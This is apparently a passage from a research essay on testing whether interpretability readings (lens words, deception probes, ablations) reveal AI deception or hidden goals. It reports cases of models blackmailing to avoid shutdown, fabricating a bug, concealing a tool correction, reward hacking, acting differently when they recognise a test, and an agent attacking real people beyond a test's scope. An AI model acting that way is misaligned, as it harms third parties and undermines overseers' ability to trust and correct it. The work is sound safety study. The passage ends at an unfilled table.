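A difference in computation matters in practice only if some input, update or intervention of interest makes the models behave differently. For modular addition, anyone can check all 3,481 pairs of inputs. If two networks answer every pair correctly and nobody alters them, a user who needs only the sums doesn't need to know which algorithm each network uses. The difference would matter to an engineer planning to compress the networks by removing some of the circles.

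New inputs alone can reveal the differences between McCoy's models. A user whose sentences resembled MNLI would notice little, but one who needed to know who did what to whom would get very different results from different models. Updates can reveal them too. Averaging the weights of two models from the same cluster would probably produce a model that worked about as well, but averaging across clusters could produce a worse one, even on ordinary examples. More training may not remove the differences. On the related task of recognising paraphrased questions, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between clusters could drift across it, while models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it.

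Some differences between models appear only under interventions that change several variables at once. For any number r, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* constructs two causal models that have the same observed history and differ in one hidden value, but no intervention on fewer than r variables can tell them apart. If r is 2 or more, an auditor who changes one variable at a time will never find the difference, but checking the hidden value directly would reveal it without any intervention.

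The relevant changes also depend on what the auditor plans to do. An auditor approving a model for a fixed set of inputs may need only its answers on those inputs. But if the auditor wants to suppress a behaviour with an ablation that worked in another model, the two models need to respond alike to that ablation, even if users would never see a difference between them.

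## What a deception-related reading shows about deception or hidden goals

When the word "fake" appears in a lens list, or a deception probe gives a high score, an auditor still has to find out whether the model holds the state that the reading suggests and whether that state affects the behaviour under investigation. The auditor sees only the first column of this table:

| Reading | Suspected state | Possible example | Error it invites |
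|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Used | "Fake" appears because the model has recognised a test, which helps to restrain it | Assuming that the state serves the purpose the auditor fears |
| Present | Unused | "Reward" appears while a model multiplies two numbers | Blaming the state for the behaviour, or trying to fix the behaviour by removing it |
| Absent | Used | A well-practised form of cheating runs without any related word in the lens | Clearing a model that acts on the state |
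| Absent | Unused | A model does harm that it does not represent as deceptive | Clearing the whole model because one suspected state is missing |

Gurnee and colleagues warn about the third case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Spanish continuations suggest that some automatic processing bypasses the J-space, and a misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might bypass it too.

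Another of their experiments may illustrate the second case. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens immediately afterwards, yet the model argued for the assigned option 88% of the time and never for its earlier choice. An auditor might call this a suppressed objection. The model also ended its turn early in 11% of cases, but without an intervention, nobody can tell whether the state caused this, had some other less visible effect, or had no effect.

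### What the word "fake" can reflect

The word "fake" in a readout may refer to the material a model is reading, a test it has recognised, a behaviour it has learned about, or something it intends to do. The audit cases that Gurnee and colleagues studied show how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart.

In one case, an automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned false reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At a position inside those reports, the lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The simplest explanation is that these words described the reports. But the model then ignored the reports and told the user about research progress it had invented, so "fake" would also describe its own answer. The list does not show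 whether the model was already preparing that answer.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and did not tell the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the lens before the tool had returned anything, so there was not yet an error to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared just after the wrong output, when the model could have intended to conceal the substitution, but the system prompt could also explain it.

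Words associated with tests can also appear in a readout for innocent reasons. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of Sonnet 4.5's turn when it was instructed to play one of 40 characters, but not when it spoke as Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple score for evaluation awareness. It is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in prose. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. The J-lens score ranked a random flagged position above a random unflagged one 85% of the time.

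That agreement is useful, but flagged positions are so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber them. A threshold that wrongly selected 1% of the other positions would produce more than 900 false alarms. The score rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test, and fell when they rewrote test prompts to resemble real use. Still, 6 of 16 evaluation suites scored no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

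A lens reading most plausibly reflects an intention when a deception-related word appears before the act and nothing in the text suggests that word. In one session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception, and stayed while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. In a separate test, the model had a second AI agent approve its action and then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

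The transcripts already show what the model did in these two cases, but the lens readings may help distinguish knowing deception from a mistake. Their timing fits an intention, but it also fits a running description of a decision made elsewhere in the network. If "fake" were part of the decision, removing it might change whether the model inserted the bug, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

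An auditor can also score lower for interpreting a reading cautiously. One test of automated investigators used a transcript in which Opus 4.6 saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, then answered 42 when the user asked for a random odd number. An investigator with J-lens lists found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and called its evidence that the model suspected a test "suggestive but far from conclusive". It averaged 4.5 out of 10 on the claims about this transcript, while an investigator with NLA descriptions averaged 10. The answer key came from earlier work with NLAs, so the perfect score shows agreement with that work and does not confirm what caused the model's answer.

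### The blackmail experiment

Gurnee and colleagues used an intervention to test one deception-related reading from a production model, Sonnet 4.5. The model played an assistant with access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut the assistant down that day was having an affair.

Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail", over the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" over the shutdown announcement. At the last position before the model's turn, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

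The model never attempted blackmail in 180 unmodified runs, although an auditor could interpret this sequence as a plan forming. The model may have considered blackmail and rejected it, or the words may reflect the kind of story the emails resemble. The word "assassination" is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the sequence as a plan, since the scenario gave an email assistant no obvious way to assassinate anyone.

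"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To find out whether recognising the test restrained the model, the researchers chose 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", that had each appeared among the top 20 J-lens words somewhere in the six prompts. They ablated the directions for these words at every token position, in the layers where the lens is informative, and ran each prompt 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without.

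| Measurement | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| 95% Wilson interval for attempts, if runs are independent | 0% to 2.1% | 4.3% to 12.0% |

Chance is a poor explanation for these runs, because if the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group only about once in 10,000 experiments.

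However, 30 runs of the same prompt are likely to resemble one another, so the interval is probably too narrow. For example, if the correlation between runs of the same prompt were 0.1, the effective sample size would be

180 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 46

and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 18%. Six prompts also give limited evidence about other blackmail scenarios. Even if attempts had risen on all six, that pattern would occur by chance one time in 64 if each prompt were equally likely to go up or down.

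The experiment also lacks an important control. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ablation with no ablation, and neither their account of the experiment nor their appendix on evaluation awareness reports the effect of removing the same number of random directions, or directions for unrelated words. They used such controls elsewhere, including in the experiment on naming and avoiding a country. Without one here, we can't rule out that the ablation damaged something else that helps the model refuse. Any such damage cannot have been too severe, because the model still declined in 93% of the ablated runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

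The fall in stated awareness from 71% to 3% is also hard to interpret. The outside reviewer objected that the ablation may only have made the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and that the absence of those words may have changed the rest of the response.

The unmodified runs offer a rough check on this objection. In about 52 of them, the model did not say that the scenario was a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of those either. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce the 7.2% rate seen under ablation, those runs should have included about four attempts. The chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 50, again treating runs as independent. So the model's failure to mention the test probably does not explain the effect by itself. The model may have recognised the test silently in those 52 runs, or the ablation may have done more than remove the recognition.

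Suppressing an SAE feature produced a similar change in what the model said. The feature responds strongly to technical prose about subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so an auditor might label it "technical exposition". But it also responds to hoax science papers, and its J-lens list includes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing it on the blackmail prompt reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The researchers do not report whether blackmail became more common.

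The most likely explanation for the ablation result is that recognising the test helped to restrain Sonnet 4.5 in these prompts. An auditor therefore has reason to distrust the model's clean record in the unmodified runs. The result does not show that the model has a lasting goal of self-preservation, or how often it would attempt blackmail in a real company. The ablation removed 28 directions but left the artificial emails in place, and a real mailbox would differ from the test in many ways.

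### Two models with known flaws

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to two model organisms. Because they know how these models were trained, they can compare each reading with its likely source.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the first by training a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then using reinforcement learning in coding environments. The model learned to cheat on many tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chat, but it remained misaligned on coding tasks where it acted as an agent.

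Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of the model on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They counted words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" among the top ten J-lens words at the start of the response.

| Version | Training so far | Deception-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No documents about cheating and no reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| Documents only | Synthetic documents about cheating | Already substantial |
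| After coding practice | The documents, then reinforcement learning that taught the model to cheat | Stronger |
| After safety training | All of the above, then safety training | Weaker, but still present |

One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers, and nothing in it called for deception. The baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three versions' lists had words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

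The reading is hard to interpret as an intention to cheat because of the version trained only on documents about cheating, which had not yet had the reinforcement learning that taught the behaviour. The documents might have made that version inclined to cheat, or only taught it to associate coding with fraud. The increase after coding practice fits a growing inclination, but practice could also have strengthened the association. A useful comparison would be a model trained on similar documents that describe the same tricks but teach it to avoid them.

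The signal also varied with where it was read. It was strongest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I", and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity, although the clearest reading came from a word that the researchers had supplied.

The second model organism, from Marks and colleagues, had a hidden objective. Its training taught it that the reward models used to train AI systems have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens words when it was asked about itself, for a banana bread recipe, and "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a baseline model, or in the misaligned model when it was read with the logit lens.

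Adding chocolate cannot help to answer the arithmetic question, so the reading there seems to be a persistent sign of how the model was trained and may have no role in the multiplication. Counts were highest on prompts where a known bias applied, such as the recipe, but this does not show that "reward" or "bias" caused the model to add chocolate. Testing that would require changing those directions and checking whether the model still adds chocolate to recipes.

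The researchers also knew which words to look for. Most of the words on the list were ones like "assistant", "chat" and "bot", which are unremarkable at the start of a response. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have overlooked "reward" and "bias", or noticed them without guessing that they were connected to chocolate.

The results from Gurnee and colleagues support using the J-lens for screening, because it distinguished these misaligned models from their baselines on ordinary prompts. But they do not report an intervention on either reading, so their results do not show that the words' directions caused the cheating or the biased answers. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that removing those directions would make either model safe.

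The same study contains an example of the missing test. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In one benchmark, the model had to summarise a session in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens.

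Ablating 176 related J-lens vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the new directions produced most of the improvement. On a second benchmark about role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, the same kind of ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of that effect may therefore be unrelated to what the training added.

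### Deception probes on honest text

A deception probe gives the auditor a number rather than a list of words like the J-lens does, and the word "deception" in its name can make the result seem more specific than it is. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on text that was false or sounded deceptive but was not meant to mislead anyone.

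One probe was trained on "Instructed-Pairs", a dataset in which the model completes statements of fact after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The other was trained on "Roleplaying", in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie. Every response in the new tests was honest in context, so any response a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

| Honest responses | False positives |
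|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactual statements, and an actor reciting a false excuse | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| A medieval peasant stating mistaken beliefs | 96% for the Roleplaying probe, 4% for the Instructed-Pairs probe |
| An alien describing Earth, and paraphrases or translations of a character's lie | Below 36% for both probes |

In one recital, the model played a student in a rehearsal and repeated the scripted line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Nobody in the conversation could have mistaken the excuse for the model's own. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes may respond to role-play, false information or deception as a topic, and do not isolate an intention to deceive.

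The lower rates in the other tests don't show that the probes detected honesty. In one example, the alien correctly named Russia as the largest country, so the response was mostly true. The translations and paraphrases reused lies from the original dataset but often added honest comments about the rewording. The probes' scores were averaged over the whole response, so those comments may have offset a high score on the lie itself.

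These results cover only two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn against generalising to other methods. The test also put the Instructed-Pairs probe at some disadvantage, because it was trained on unfinished statements but tested on complete responses. Still, an auditor who treated either probe's readings as direct evidence of deceptive intent would have accused the model of deception in nearly every sarcastic answer.

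Probes trained on requested deception have a related problem. A model that lies on instruction is cooperating with the user. A probe can separate these lies from honest answers by detecting the instruction or the role, without detecting anything they share with spontaneous lies. The kernel session is much closer to spontaneous deception, because the task was to find a real bug and the model fabricated one after failing. High accuracy on requested lies does not show how well a probe would detect that kind of fabrication.

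Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes became unreliable when the subject changed, when statements contained negation, or when the model wrote the text itself instead of reading text from another source. They also cite Smith and colleagues' argument that many apparently deceptive responses may be reflexive reactions to cues rather than strategic.

The labels in a deception benchmark can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues examined the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, a role-play benchmark, and found that 27 had at least one prompt that left out a fact needed to judge the answer. In one, a client has a certificate for a $50,000 charitable donation and asks the model to present it to the tax authority. The grader has the information that the donation never took place, but the prompt omits it. A model that presents the certificate would be labeled deceptive even though nothing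 in the prompt showed that the certificate was false. A probe that also classified this response as deceptive would look more accurate because it matched a wrong label.

### When a model calls an attack harmful and still attacks

A model's statements about its own actions are also a readout. A security incident in July 2026 shows why auditors can't assume that such statements explain the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

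Most of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The model might have attacked because it mistook real people for part of the test. When the incident became public in August, the institute did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

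In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the evaluation in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

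The stated belief that the targets were simulated might have caused the attacks, or the model might have attacked without it. One way to find out would be to tell the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If the belief were the main cause and the model accepted the correction, it should attack less often.

An unchanged attack rate would still not rule out a mistaken belief, because changing a prompt does not guarantee the change in internal state that the researcher intends. The targets in such a replay are simulated, so a model that doubted the statement that they were real would be right, even if its reasons were poor.

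Answers to direct questions leave a similar uncertainty. Mythos 5 could judge an attack harmful when asked in a separate conversation, but that answer doesn't show whether it made the judgement during the attack. It may not have made the judgement (an absent state), or it may have made it and attacked anyway (an unused state).

In the blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after researchers removed directions associated with recognising a test, but here Mythos 5 often attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated. An auditor therefore cannot treat evaluation awareness as a consistent sign of either restraint or danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

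## How to test whether a reading reflects a state the model uses

An auditor who sees "reward" in a lens list can test whether the model uses the corresponding state by changing that state and measuring what happens. The test has six steps:

1. State the claim and the rival explanations.
2. Choose outcomes on which the explanations predict different results.
3. Choose where and how to intervene.
4. Run controls.
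5. Repeat the test on fresh prompts.
6. Report what remains undecided.

An auditor has to predict how the model's output will change before intervening. Almost any large change to a model's activations will alter its output somehow, so an auditor who has predicted nothing can take nearly any effect as confirmation that the model uses the state.

### The claim and its rivals

"The model uses this state" is too vague to test. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of intervention studies, describe a common measure of a state's importance, its indirect effect:

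IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z is the internal state, z₁ is its natural value, and m is the measured outcome. do(z = z₂) means the researcher sets the state to z₂, which might be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. A testable claim specifies all of these. For example, removing the "reward" direction at the start of the response makes the model less likely to add chocolate when a user asks for a recipe. If the auditor changes the prompts, the site or the replacement value, the effect may change.

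Several explanations usually fit the same reading. A model that refuses a request may have represented it as toxic, or may have reacted to something superficial, such as a mention of a demographic group. Mueller and colleagues point out that a refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to generalise.

A reading can also be a trace of the prompt. Shalev Merin (2026, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*) gave the language model Ouro-1.4B sets of questions that differed by only one word. By comparing the versions, a classifier could identify with 99–100% accuracy, from the last token of the prompt, which colour an irrelevant sentence had mentioned. Every varied token left such a trace. A probe that seems to detect a value the model has computed may therefore be detecting the inputs to that computation.

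A simple baseline can show whether a reading provides information beyond the text itself. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes using a J-lens to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and a baseline built from word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required in advance.

### Outcomes that separate the explanations

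A single question is rarely enough, because a model can use a state for one purpose and not for another. In the Spanish experiment, an auditor who only asked for the name of the language would have concluded that the model used the state. One who only asked for a continuation would have concluded the opposite. For a reading such as "reward", the auditor should measure at least four kinds of outcome:

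- **Report:** the model answers questions about reward models.
- **Flexible use:** it works out which of two answers a reward model would score higher.
- **Routine use:** it continues an article about reward models.
- **Action:** it does the thing that worries the auditor, such as adding an ingredient that reward models favour.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that the apparent effect of an ablation can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position in Sonnet 4.5, across a band of layers. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a given passage. But it reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, and made the model worse at translation and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5.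 On the same maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

For each outcome, the auditor writes down the rate that each explanation predicts and the smallest change that would count as an effect. If all the explanations predict the same rate, the outcome cannot distinguish between them, but it can still serve as a control.

### Where to intervene

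An intervention can fail because it comes too early or too late in the network. Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "undue" and swapped "undue" for "rural". The model answered "urban" only when they made the swap in layers 18–20. At layer 12, the J-lens showed only formatting tokens at that position, and from layer 21 later tokens already carried information about the original word. Swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" failed at every layer. The lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, by which time changing that token no longer affected the answer.

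An auditor can find the useful layers by patching the entire vector at one token, one layer at a time, and recording where the answer changes, as Zahedi and colleagues did with the city token in the Dallas prompt. If patching the whole vector at a site has no effect, a failed edit to one direction there is little evidence about whether the model uses the concept elsewhere.

The result of a test depends on the tool used to split the state as well as on the location tested. Kawada and Kellis found that the J-space part of Llama's state played no role in whether the model accepted a supplied answer. Replacing the whole state in layers 19–30, however, lowered acceptance from 46.7% to zero. When they split the state with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), replacing only the part built from the 25 strongest SAE features lowered acceptance to 11.7%, and replacing only the remainder lowered it to 6.7%.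 An auditor who had tested only the J-space part might have concluded that the model did not use this state at all. The effects of the two SAE parts add up to more than the total effect, so Kawada and Kellis do not assign a share to each.

### What each intervention supports

| Test | Intervention | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ablate the state's direction | Necessity: the outcome depends on the state on these prompts |
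| Insertion | Add the direction where it is weak or absent | Sufficiency: the state can produce the outcome in this context |
| Swap | Exchange two concepts | Specificity: the outcome depends on which concept the state represents |
| Clamping | Hold one state fixed while changing another | Mediation: the effect passes through the state held fixed |

For a direction v of length 1, the ablation formula given earlier simplifies to

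h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). To remove several overlapping directions, the auditor finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them, puts these in the columns of a matrix U, and computes h − UUᵀh. Subtracting the projection onto each original direction would remove the shared part more than once.

If ablating the state changes the outcome, the state was necessary for the original result on those prompts. If it does not, the model may have a backup, or the ablation may have left much of the information in place. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with directions that distinguish eleven languages. In three of the four models they studied, removing ten such directions at selected layers cut an existing classifier's accuracy to between 24% and 36%. But a new classifier trained on the edited activations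 identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the ablation had left other ways of reading the language intact.

Insertion means steering the activation h to h + αv. The auditor should choose α so that the activation's component along v is as large as it is on prompts where the concept is naturally present. A much larger α may produce effects that the direction doesn't have in normal use. Whether insertion is sufficient to produce a behavior also depends on the context. The "lightning" vector described earlier produced the word only when the model reached the point of naming its thought.

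A swap uses the formula given earlier, h′ = h + V(c′ − c), where c holds the activation's coordinates along the two concept vectors in V, and c′ is c with its entries exchanged. It can be particularly good evidence because the auditor predicts a specific new answer, which general damage to the model would rarely produce. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a history of choices ending in A and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these states changed the model's choice from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad case, so the effect could not have come from damage that simply favoured one letter.

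Clamping uses the same coordinates. If c₀ contains their values in the unmodified run, then

h′ = h + V(c₀ − c)

restores them while another intervention is under way. If this cancels the other intervention's effect, the effect passed through those coordinates. This is how Gurnee and colleagues traced most of the remainder's effect on two-hop answers to the J-space. Clamping alone does not show that the mediating state represents what its label suggests.

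### Controls for general damage

Any large enough edit can disturb a model, so the auditor repeats the intervention with random directions. The change to the activation must be the same size in both cases. Ablating one random direction usually changes the activation too little, because the activation has only a small component along that direction. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the component is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. The auditor should rescale the random change to match the real one.

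When a test disables components of the network, the random components disabled as a control should come from the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads that seemed most specialised in copying J-space content between tokens, and the rate at which the model reported an injected thought fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling equal numbers of random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

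Random directions can be too easy a comparison. In the experiment by Punglia and colleagues, removing random directions left the original language classifier at 100% accuracy at the selected layers. But removing the directions along which activations varied most, which the researchers found without language labels, also disrupted the classifier in three models. Comparing only with random directions would have made the language directions look more special than they were.

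A direction may also overlap with those that encode a simpler signal. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B problems that required combining two digits into an intermediate value b. In 30% of pairs, patching the directions associated with b at the end of the equation changed the value that the model later wrote. The figure fell to 2% after Shalev Merin removed the overlap with directions that encoded a digit copied from the equation, so most of the apparent effect of b had come from the copied digit.

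The auditor also checks that the output remains coherent, because a model that can no longer write coherent emails will also stop writing threatening ones. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem when they ablated J-space content while models described their experiences. Haiku 4.5's text became incoherent before its content changed in any interesting way, so they ran the experiment only on larger models.

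An intervention can have side effects even when the model's text stays coherent. In one intervention, Punglia and colleagues edited ten language directions in Qwen2.5-7B, which raised its accuracy on maths problems from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The researchers obtained similar accuracy gains without editing activations, by writing the worked examples in the prompt in English or Chinese. So the higher score was weak evidence that the intervention had improved the model's reasoning. An auditor should measure performance on tasks that the suspected state should not affect, and check all the requirements of the task that it should affect.

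*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* objects that an ablation may only discourage the model from writing certain words. Longer responses therefore need another control, in which the auditor leaves the activations alone and blocks those words in the output. If blocking words such as "fake" and "test" changes the model's actions as much as the ablation does, the ablation gives no extra evidence of a silent state. Multiple-choice answers reduce the problem because the model does not have to write the affected words.

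### Known cases and random networks

An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret unless the same intervention has worked in a case where the model certainly uses the state. Shalev Merin tested such a case with prompts asking for the capital of the country that contains a named city. Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country to answer, but never writes the country's name.

Shalev Merin first replaced the whole state at the city's last token with the state for a city in another country. The model then gave the other country's capital in 85% of pairs. Replacing only the directions associated with the country produced that capital in 79% of pairs, and replacing random directions had almost no effect. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could read the country 92–100% of the time in the middle and later layers, but replacing either the whole state or the country directions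 there didn't change the answer in the layers tested. The method therefore gave the right result both where the model used the state and where the state was readable but unused.

The same study shows why the test itself needs checking. Shalev Merin tested whether a state contained a computed value, such as a + b, or only a general mixture of a and b. The test used pairs of problems that differed only in whether the model had to add or subtract. If the state contains the computed value, the sum should be easier to read from it in addition problems and the difference in subtraction problems.

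The first version of this test failed to detect a computed value just before the model wrote it. Classifiers could read even arbitrary functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, so the sum and the difference could not stand out. Shalev Merin then measured how much of the variation in the activations each value explained. To set a threshold, Shalev Merin scored 420 sets of synthetic states made only from copies and general mixtures of the inputs. The highest score was 0.19, so the threshold was set at 0.30.

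Of another 420 synthetic sets, none passed. Real states from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, recorded just before the models wrote a computed value, scored 0.65 and 0.48. Without the known case, an auditor would have taken the first version's failure as evidence that Qwen had not computed the value. Even the improved version detects only that a value is present. In small transformers, it gave positive results even at positions where nothing used the value.

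A randomly initialised network is a different kind of known case because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

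The equivalent test for a probe is to train it on copies of the network with random weights. If T is the probe's accuracy on the real network and T_b is its accuracy on random copy b, the p-value from B copies is

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues tested probes on BERT against probes on 20 random copies of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the usual 0.05 threshold if even one random copy matches the trained network.

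Running the same method on a random network helps to catch readings that come from the input or from the flexibility of the method. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that some intervention-based methods can find apparent explanations in random networks, so auditors who search for a mapping between activations and concepts should use this control too. But a reading from a trained model can easily pass this test even if the model never uses the information. For a suspected hidden goal, a closer comparison is a model with the same training except for the part thought to have created the goal.

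### Fresh prompts and regenerated runs

An auditor who tests many directions will find some that, by chance, seem to work. With 20 independent tests of directions that have no effect, at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. The auditor should therefore choose the direction, layers and strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, the contrast between two sets of features shrank when the researchers did this.

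The new prompts should also break accidental associations. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had language models play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and exchange short messages before each round. They looked for a direction that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. A simple average might have mixed the message's content with the partner's last move, so they gave each move equal weight. They found the direction using 65% of the decisions and kept the rest for testing.

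In a multi-step task, the auditor has to regenerate everything that follows the intervention. If a player changes its move in round two, its partner may respond differently in round three. Rescoring the old transcript would miss this because the transcript still contains the partner's response to the original move. Lorè and colleagues removed the direction each time a model chose a move and let the game continue. They paired each game with an unmodified one that used the same setting and random seed. In both models they tested, removing the direction in late layers made players switch moves more often.

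After intervening on an agent that writes code or sends email, the auditor should generate new tool outputs and new replies from other agents. An old error message would describe code that the modified agent never wrote. Comparing whole runs requires many of them, because small random differences early in a run can grow.

### Results that remain undecided

A test needs one standard for concluding that a model uses a state and another for concluding that it does not. Shalev Merin counted a state as used if patching its directions changed the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than patching random ones, with a confidence interval above zero. A state counted as unused only if the upper end of the interval was below 2 points. Results in between were unclear. If replacing the whole state also failed, the test gave no result.

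These standards left one of the study's main questions open. In word problems such as a + b − c, Ouro-1.4B's activations contained information about a + b just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer. Patching the relevant directions changed that digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. This effect was too small to count as use, but it was large enough that the study could not rule use out.

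To conclude that a model does not use a state, an auditor needs enough trials and a sensitive enough test. Even if an intervention never changes the answer, the upper 95% limit on its effect falls to 2% only after about 150 independent trials. In one of Shalev Merin's experiments, removing the overlap with other signals left only 35–54% of the directions of interest. Similar patches had worked reliably in known cases only when at least 55% remained, so their failure in that experiment was weak evidence that the model did not use the state.

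### A worked example: "reward" as knowledge or as a goal

This example and all of its numbers are invented. The model resembles the organism with the hidden objective described earlier. "Reward" appears in the J-lens at the start of its responses, and it often adds chocolate to recipes that do not call for it. The auditor compares two explanations:

- **Knowledge:** the model uses the state to answer questions about reward models. It adds chocolate out of a separate habit and otherwise writes for the reader.
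- **Goal:** the model uses the state to choose content that it expects a reward model to favour.

The auditor finds the useful layers by patching, then ablates "reward" throughout the response. Questions about reward models are multiple-choice, so the model can answer them without writing that word.

The auditor also needs a case where pleasing the reader and pleasing a reward model require different actions. Some recipe requests include the note "Our readers dislike cinnamon, but the reward model favours it." If the model writes for its readers, it should leave out the cinnamon. The auditor then swaps "readers" and "reward" at the tokens of the note, which should reverse the model's choice. As a positive control, the auditor asks who favours cinnamon, and the swap reverses the answer in 91% of trials.

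Each rate below comes from 200 fresh prompts, and the auditor wrote down the predictions before running the tests.

| Intervention | Outcome | Predicted: knowledge | Predicted: goal | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
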